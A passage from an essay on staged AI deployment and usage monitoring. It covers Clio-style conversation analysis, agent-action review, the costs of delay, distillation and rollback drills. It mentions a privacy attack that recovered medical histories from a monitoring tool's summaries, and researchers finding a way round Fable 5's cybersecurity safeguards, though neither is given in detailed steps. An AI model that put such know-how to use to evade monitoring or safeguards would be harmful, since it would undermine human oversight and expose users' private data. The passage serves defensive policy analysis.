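Clio is much weaker on rare uses. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% broke its rules on elections, or about five conversations. If the next week's sample had contained ten, the increase could easily have been chance. An analyst who discarded groups of fewer than 50 conversations would need a sample of about 2.5 million for such a use to form a group large enough to keep. At Clio's 2024 prices, that would cost about $1,200, so larger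 samples are affordable. But no sample size helps much with a single catastrophic misuse, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge.

*Hodoscope* (2026) applies a similar idea to the actions of AI agents. It picks out patterns and leaves people to decide whether they are misbehaviour, so it can find problems that no existing rule covers. It measures success by how few actions a reviewer has to examine before finding a real problem. This is a sensible way to judge any search for unlisted uses, because there is far more data than reviewers have time to examine.

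Summaries do not remove all risk to privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient conversations they targeted. An earlier outside audit for Anthropic could not identify any real user.

Some of the people watching should work outside the developer, because outsiders can ask questions that the developer's staff would not think of or would prefer not to ask. In spring 2026, three outside institutions designed their own studies of how people use Claude, using the same tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes this as probably the first time outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

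Unintended uses that emerge slowly are hard to trace if the older records have been deleted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers of Mythos 5.2 must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This period suits uses that appear as quickly as the sweepers did. But if someone discovers a fraud after eight months and Anthropic has deleted the older conversations, the company can determine when the fraud began only from whatever summaries it kept. Storing a monthly count for each group of uses would preserve much of this history without keeping the conversations.

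### Is the delay worth it?

Waiting has a cost, because people who could benefit from a capability go without it. A stage is worth the delay if

chance that it reveals a harmful use × harm it would prevent > daily benefit × days × share of people who must wait

Suppose a feature would be worth $200,000 a day to the public, and a 30-day stage withholds it from 90% of people. The delay costs $5.4 million. If the stage has a 10% chance of revealing a use that would otherwise cause $100 million in harm, its expected benefit is $10 million, and the developer should wait. Extending the stage to a year would cost another $60 million, and the lags in the table give little reason to expect much additional benefit.

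Selected users are often unlike the people who later cause trouble, and lengthening the stage doesn't fix this. Cisco employees, for example, are unlikely to discover that a model is good at making false claims about damaged parcels. A developer could recruit more varied participants, such as market traders, students and fraud investigators, and pay a prize for any profitable use that its staff had not listed. Ethereum's developers could offer real money to whoever took the most test coins from volunteers playing ordinary users. Paid participants would still miss uses motivated by feelings such as loneliness or spite, because those feelings are hard to induce with money.

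Competition also weakens the case for waiting. If a rival has already released a model that allows the same use, holding back a second one prevents little harm. A developer that is losing customers also has a reason to read ambiguous results as reassuring.

Open-weight models now tend to match the leading hosted ones within months. Some developers achieve this partly by distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic complains that others have released distilled models without comparable safeguards. It estimates that new defences have cut the data these developers collect from Claude by 90 to 99%. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but open-weight models that catch up within months make staged deployment difficult however they are built.

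When an open-weight model will soon match a hosted one, staged deployment can prevent less, but observing the hosted model becomes more valuable. Suppose the open-weight model catches up six months after the hosted one is ready. If the developer limits access to the hosted model for one month and then opens it to general use for five, it can see most of the uses that appear quickly and tell banks, shops or wallet makers what to prepare for. If only selected partners have access for all six months, fraudsters may first try the capability on an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

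### What to settle before the first stage

Developers should write down the conditions for expansion before they see any results. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, recommends widening access gradually, with acceptance criteria and rollback triggers. The developer of a photo editor might commit to moving from 1% to 10% of users after 30 days if a random sample of 30,000 edits contains no sexual image of a real person, analysts have reviewed the 200 fastest-growing groups of requests, and staff have switched the feature off within an hour in a drill. A clean sample of that size rules out rates above about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but only for the misuse being checked. The review of fast-growing groups is meant to find uses that nobody thought to check for.

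Developers need to reserve staff time for that review, since known harms can easily take up all of it. A developer could set aside a fifth of its reviewers' time for uses that aren't on any list. The reserve should also include people who can write a policy and build a filter, because OpenAI was slow to deal with some misuse of GPT-3 when it had no policy covering it. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It could plan that move because it knew the launch was coming, but a developer can't plan around an unlisted use in the same way.

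Outside reports matter because outsiders publicised all three fast uses in the table. A trading firm counted the sweepers, an independent researcher counted the dust transfers, and a campaign group counted Grok's images. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a programme for security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It also proposed rating each report by how much new capability the method gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes and how easily others could find it.

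A programme for security researchers won't reach everyone who notices a new use. For example, a shopkeeper who receives 300 suspicious refund claims has not found a way around any safeguard, and may never have used the model that wrote them. Developers therefore also need a simple way for people who are not their customers to report what they notice.

Developers need to practise withdrawing a model before an emergency. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted it and Mythos 5 under export controls, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on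 1 July, after 19 days.

The suspension shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but also that withdrawing it from everyone is disruptive. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models, including competitors', could do everything described in the Amazon report. If so, the suspension prevented little harm while depriving every user of the model, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The eventual remedy was much narrower, a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Developers should prepare narrower restrictions in advance, for example by feature, type of request or group of customers.

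Restoring an older model can also require restoring the data and software it relied on. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends recording everything each released version depends on and rolling it all back as one unit. A practice rollback will show whether the record is complete. These drills are easiest during limited access, before users have grown attached to the model or built a business on it. The failed attempt to restrict data on Bitcoin came after several projects had begun to depend on the features it targeted.

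None of these switches works on downloaded weights. A developer can run hosted stages first, but the results only partly carry over, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards and train it on their own data. Waiting to release the weights until the hosted version has been in general use for a year would probably expose the fast uses, but by then competitors would have overtaken the model. Uses that take as long to emerge as inscriptions did would still appear only after the developer could no longer withdraw the model.
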